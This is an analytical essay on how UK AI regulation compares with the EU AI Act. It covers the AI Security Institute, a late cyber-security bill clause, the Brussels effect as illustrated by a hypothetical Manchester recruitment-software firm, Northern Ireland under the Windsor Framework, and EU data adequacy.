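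Sanchez-Graells criticised the government's response to general-purpose models in 2023. Ministers gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce inside government, weeks after publishing a white paper that offered regulators no money. He argued that this drew resources and power away from the regulators on whom the white paper's plan relied. The funding figures support his point about resources, since regulators got a tenth of that sum the following year. His point about power is harder to support. The taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute, can test models and advise ministers but cannot order a company to do anything. Regulators kept their legal powers, but none had the staff to do the taskforce's work, and they still have few experts. The institute now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial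 Intelligence Policy*.

The consequences are clearest for a developer whose model exceeds the EU's computing threshold.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the authorities | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will | No duty |
| Testing for serious risks | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Reporting serious incidents | Compulsory | No general duty; personal data breaches must be reported |
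| Official access to the model | The Commission can demand it | By agreement with the developer |
| Withdrawing a dangerous model | The Commission can order it | No power specific to AI models |
| Fines | Specific to model providers | Only under general laws such as data protection |

By early December 2026, the Commission had held enforcement powers over model providers for only four months, which would hardly be long enough for a contested case to end in a fine. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet the duties, though Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Much of the system still relies on developers' own tests, but the Commission can check those tests without asking permission.

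British testers have to ask developers for access to their models. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had been working closely with the developers and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The AI Security Institute was by then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the voluntary arrangement does produce results. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that such cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

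### From the 2024 response to the October 2026 clause

The British government had accepted early on that voluntary cooperation might not last. Its February 2024 response kept the sector-led approach for most AI but set out initial ideas for binding duties on the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose systems. It would legislate only if existing law and voluntary measures proved inadequate and it could target the risks without unduly holding back innovation and competition. The Labour government elected that July promised "appropriate legislation" for the developers of the most powerful models but introduced no such bill.

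In autumn 2026, ministers turned to a bill already going through Parliament. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page says the bill covers the security of computer systems that essential activities depend on. On 12 October, Narayan said the government was considering how to use the bill against AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control, for instance by having near misses reported. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the resulting government amendment to 19 October and says it aims to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

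Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause much more broadly. She argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. She objects that ministers introduced such a wide power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving little time for scrutiny.

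These accounts are compatible, because a clause can have a narrow purpose and still give ministers wide powers to make regulations. Smith overstates the change when she says the British state would be able to regulate AI for the first time, because general laws already apply to it. Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger. Parliament can approve or reject secondary legislation but rarely amends it, so if the important duties come later in that form, the late debate on the clause was the main chance to limit them.

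Smith also warns that regulation delays access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no binding duties on AI models, so such duties cannot explain its figure. The four-point difference is a better guide than the full 11% to how many releases the EU's extra rules might delay or prevent, though other differences between the two markets may explain part of it.

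Even on Smith's reading, the clause would not give the UK an equivalent of the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. The EU's duties depend mainly on what a model can do, whereas the British power would depend on whether an essential service relied on it. The power could therefore cover a model used in the electricity grid but not a more capable one that no essential service used. In that respect, the clause extends sector-led regulation up the supply chain rather than replacing it.

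Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted to go further. Parliament's amendment papers show that he sought changes to accompany a separate clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the AI Security Institute, which would have given those powers to the body that had the expertise. In November, after the government had tabled its own clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment among ten gaps in the British system.

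The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December. The bill's main provisions would require data centres and providers of digital and managed IT services to report significant incidents within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours.

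The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promises that the government will pass the bill and add a commitment to review whether the new rules should cover government services. For now, then, the bill leaves out much of the public sector, and Sanchez-Graells complained that the white paper did too. The announcement, dated 30 November, also asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them the AI Security Institute's help in evaluating their models.

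## The pull of EU law on UK firms

A British company can end up following EU rules on AI that the UK Parliament never adopted. The AI Act applies directly to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, or whose systems produce output that people use there. Companies may also follow EU rules at home because one product is cheaper to run than two. And governments may copy EU law, or adjust their own laws to stay on good terms with the EU.

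Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad through markets rather than treaties. She calls the effect de facto when companies adopt EU rules worldwide, and de jure when foreign governments then pass similar laws, often under pressure from those companies. The effect depends on five conditions. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate it and a preference for strict rules. It must regulate something that can't move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. And companies must find it too costly or difficult to make separate versions for different markets. Roberts and colleagues give the example of the GDPR, which many multinationals chose to apply worldwide and several governments partly copied.

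### A recruitment firm in Manchester

Companies that the Act covers directly have no such choice. Article 2(1)(a) covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 2(1)(c) adds providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Higgs LLP's *Does the EU AI Act apply to your UK business?* (2026) warns British businesses not to assume that the Act doesn't concern them after Brexit.

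Suppose a small company in Manchester makes software that ranks job applicants. If it sells only to Manchester employers, who use the rankings there, the EU AI Act does not apply. The company and its customers are subject to British data protection and equality law.

If a UK firm licenses software that ranks job applicants to an employer in Dublin, the firm becomes a provider under Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, and the firm cannot claim the exemption for listed systems that pose little risk, because the software profiles people. From 2 December 2027 the firm will have to meet the high-risk requirements, assess its own compliance, appoint a representative in the EU and register the system in an EU database. The Dublin employer will need competent staff to oversee the software and will have to tell applicants about it.

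A few rules already apply to the Dublin sale. The software may not infer applicants' emotions from video interviews, because the Commission's guidelines extend the ban on emotion recognition at work to recruitment. A chatbot that interviews applicants must identify itself as a machine. The exemption for systems already on the market depends on the date of the first EU sale, so earlier sales in Manchester don't count.

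Suppose the company sells nothing in the EU, but an Irish employer pays it to screen candidates in the UK. The company runs its software in Manchester and sends a shortlist to Dublin, where the employer decides whom to interview. The employer is using the output in the EU, so Article 2(1)(c) applies and the high-risk duties start on the same date. The Act's preamble supports this reading, since it describes an EU business contracting work out to a foreign firm and explains that the rule is meant to prevent evasion. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the employer's Leeds branch receives the shortlist and makes the decision.

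Candidates in Britain would gain less from the EU's AI Act than candidates in Dublin. The Act gives people affected by AI a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but only if they are "located in the Union". A candidate in Manchester would probably have to rely on British law for an explanation.

### Would firms follow EU rules everywhere?

A UK company that also sells in the EU could build all its software to EU standards or keep a separate version for Britain. Roberts and colleagues expected the choice to depend on the type of system.

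| Type of system | Expected pull on UK firms | Start of the EU duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems on internationally connected platforms | Strong, because competing requirements are hard to follow at once | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Strong, because global manufacturers will add the EU's requirements to their existing checks | August 2028 |
| Systems with transparency duties only, such as chatbots | Weaker where companies already adapt their services to each country | August 2026, or December 2026 for marking by older generative systems |
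| Minimal-risk systems | None, because EU codes of conduct are voluntary | No specific duties |

The EU has therefore postponed the duties that Roberts and colleagues expected to influence UK firms most, so their main prediction remains untested. The duties they expected to have less influence already apply. Companies also have a reason to wait, since the technical standards are unfinished and the deadline has already moved once. The delay may give British companies more time to influence the EU's rules by helping to write those standards, as Roberts and colleagues thought they could. The British Standards Institution is still a member of the European standards bodies.

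Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, whose 2022 analysis Roberts and colleagues cite, expected the Act to strongly affect high-risk systems built into international platforms, but to have little effect on local or individually tailored ones. Recruitment software is hard to place in either category. A company that adapts its software for each employer could probably keep a separate UK version. It could also sell the same software in the UK and Ireland and complete the EU paperwork only for Ireland. UK applicants might then benefit from better testing, but would not gain any new rights.

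Roberts and colleagues suggested that the UK's lighter rules could become "effectively obsolete for several types of AI" if the EU and the US developed joint methods for managing AI risks and companies in the UK followed them. The Trump administration, in office since January 2025, has instead opposed EU digital rules. "Obsolete" was also too strong a word, because even if every exporter followed the AI Act, British law would still govern what hospitals, police forces and domestic software firms may do, and British regulators could not fine a company for breaking an EU rule.

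Other scholars doubted that the Brussels effect would serve the EU's aims. In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued that the AI Act could reduce the global reach of EU policy. The Act relies heavily on product-safety law, so countries that copy it may adopt the technical checks without the protection of fundamental rights that accompanies them in Europe.

The case for a Brussels effect is stronger for general-purpose models, whose developers are already subject to EU duties. The Centre for European Reform (2024) thought the leading developers might comply worldwide, because they want as many users as possible and user feedback improves many models. It reasoned that the UK might then not need its own rules for these models, but would also lose little by copying the EU's.

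### What British firms have done

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026, and much of it is advice to firms rather than a record of what they did. *The Tethered Bottle Cap Effect*, an undated presentation, argues that early alignment with the Act is cheaper than fixing problems later. It also asserts that some global firms are reshaping their AI governance around the Act. Consultants and law firms often sell help with compliance, so their advice is a poor guide to how many companies have changed their products.

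Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, is more restrained. Heaton, a technology adviser in Sheffield, thinks the Act imposes almost no direct obligations on a small UK firm but gives it better questions to ask. A British firm can ask for the documents that model providers must now give to businesses building on their models. A firm that sells only in Britain may have trouble enforcing that request under the Act, and one that only uses a finished AI tool is not legally building on a model. But a supplier that has already written the documents for its European customers has little reason to refuse. If suppliers do share them, British customers would gain from a modest Brussels effect at no cost.

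The evidence is better for the largest developers. Google, whose DeepMind laboratory is based in London, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI's figures on delayed releases suggest that developers usually launch in both the UK and the EU but sometimes treat the two markets separately. Neither is strong evidence about how EU law affects small UK software companies.

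### Does the UK lose by having lighter rules?

Gikay argues that incrementalism would not make British technology companies less competitive, because those that sell only in the UK would save the cost of complying with excessive rules, and exporters could adjust to the EU's requirements when they need to. He sees no need for the UK to lead the world in making rules.

The argument about exporters is reasonable, because the UK has no general AI statute and the Manchester company therefore has only one detailed set of AI rules to satisfy when it enters the Irish market. A British statute with different tests might add a second. But adjusting late can be expensive, especially if a company has to reconstruct where its training data came from or retest a finished system for bias. A company that expects to sell in the EU should therefore keep EU-style records from the start, which reduces its savings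 from the lighter rules at home. A focus on competitiveness also leaves out the job applicants, who are harmed if cheaper software treats them unfairly.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024) went further, writing that light regulation would let the UK "bypass" the AI Act's burdens, which it said had already led Meta and Apple to hold back products. That example is weak because Apple blamed its 2024 delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and Meta's dispute was mainly about data protection. Meta also paused its plans to train AI on British users' posts that summer, after questions from the UK's own data protection regulator.

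UK law can be stricter than EU law. City AM's *Data mining exposes the tension between EU alignment and AI ambition* argues that the UK has sometimes moved more slowly and less clearly than the EU in areas where Brexit was supposed to help it. In copyright, for example, EU law lets companies mine published text and data for commercial purposes unless the owner objects, while the UK's exception covers only non-commercial research.

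### Which governments copied whom

In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was promoting the UK as a home for global AI safety regulation. That month, Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote in *The Conversation* that he doubted other countries would want the British model.

He was largely right about the regulatory model, but the UK had some influence. Japan, South Korea and Canada set up AI safety institutes after the UK created its own, which suggests that its testing body was easier to copy than its five principles. South Korea also passed a general AI law, in force since January 2026, with duties for "high-impact" systems that resemble the EU's high-risk class. The EU's influence has limits too, as a Canadian bill with a similar category lapsed in January 2025.

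The British government has not copied the AI Act's risk classes. According to City AM, Rachel Reeves suggested as Chancellor that the UK would normally align with EU rules, but named AI as an area where it might need autonomy. The UK announced a ban on "nudification" apps in December 2025, before EU legislators agreed to add one to the Omnibus.

### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland has less freedom to diverge from EU law than the rest of the UK. To avoid a hard border with the Republic of Ireland, it follows many EU rules on goods under the Windsor Framework, a 2023 revision of the Brexit arrangements. When the EU amends or replaces a law listed in Annex 2 of the framework, the new version normally applies in Northern Ireland too, although members of the Northern Ireland Assembly can start a procedure called the Stormont Brake that may block it. A law on a new subject applies only if the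 UK and the EU agree to add it to the list.

In 2023 it was unclear which procedure would determine whether the AI Act applied in Northern Ireland. Roberts and colleagues warned that an AI system legal in England, Scotland and Wales could be illegal there. The UK Government (2024) concluded that most of the Act was new law and needed agreement in the Joint Committee, the UK-EU body that oversees the withdrawal agreement.

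Under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, British ministers may give that agreement only if the Assembly approves it in a cross-community vote, unless they conclude that circumstances are exceptional or that the new law would create no regulatory border with Great Britain.

A draft in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) proposed adding the Act only as far as it sets conditions for putting products on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, an Irish lawyer quoted in *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK* (Irish Legal News), called the move "arguably more symbolic than strictly necessary". Companies in Northern Ireland that sell AI products in the EU must comply anyway, but this reasoning does not cover a company that sells only in Belfast.

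Part of the Omnibus reached Northern Ireland before the main Act did. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) found that only the Omnibus's changes to the Machinery Regulation fell within the Windsor Framework, because that regulation already applied there. The EU's future AI requirements for machines, including many delivery robots, could therefore apply in Northern Ireland but not in the rest of the UK.

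The Joint Committee adopted a decision on AI on 10 November 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026*, 2026). That decision, *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (Cabinet Office, 2026), adds a new EU law to Annex 2. Such additions are not automatic, and at the same meeting the two sides left open whether to add the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

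If the decision keeps the limits of the 2025 draft, it should bring product rules into Northern Ireland but not the Act's general controls on how employers or police use AI. Recruitment software is a harder case because the AI Act treats software much like a product, while the Windsor Framework is mainly about goods. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether the high-risk duties would apply to the Manchester company's software if it were sold in Belfast. Any such duties would probably start on the EU's postponed dates.

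### Data adequacy

The Manchester company also needs its Irish customers to be able to send it applicants' personal data. They can do so without special contracts because the Commission has decided that UK law protects personal data adequately, which means to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Reusken (2024), in *Striking a Balance*, considered the UK's approach to AI in light of both adequacy and the Brussels effect. The Brussels effect works mainly through companies' choices about their products, while adequacy gives ministers a reason not to weaken data protection law.

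In 2023 Roberts and colleagues feared that the UK could lose its EU data adequacy status. The Commission's 2021 decision to grant that status was the first with a time limit, and would expire after four years unless renewed. The British government was also proposing to make the data protection regulator seek ministers' approval for its codes of practice and consider growth and innovation in its work.

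Those proposals lapsed with the bill that contained them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 dropped the need for ministers' approval but kept a duty to consider innovation. According to DAC Beachcroft's *To prioritise innovation or regulation*, keeping adequacy was a central consideration throughout the Act's passage. In July 2025 the Commission proposed renewing its adequacy decision, and it did so that December.

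Roberts and colleagues feared that the UK would lose its EU adequacy status. The UK kept it despite relaxing its limits on automated decisions, including many in recruitment, so adequacy left some room for change. Their broader argument that adequacy would constrain British reform has still held up fairly well.

The new decision expires on 27 December 2031 unless the Commission extends it, according to EDRi's *UK adequacy decision*. The Commission can ask the UK to correct a weakness within three months, and can suspend or repeal the decision if the UK does not. The Open Rights Group (2026), a campaign group, welcomed the expiry date in the draft but called for "bold measures" to make the UK's adequacy secure.
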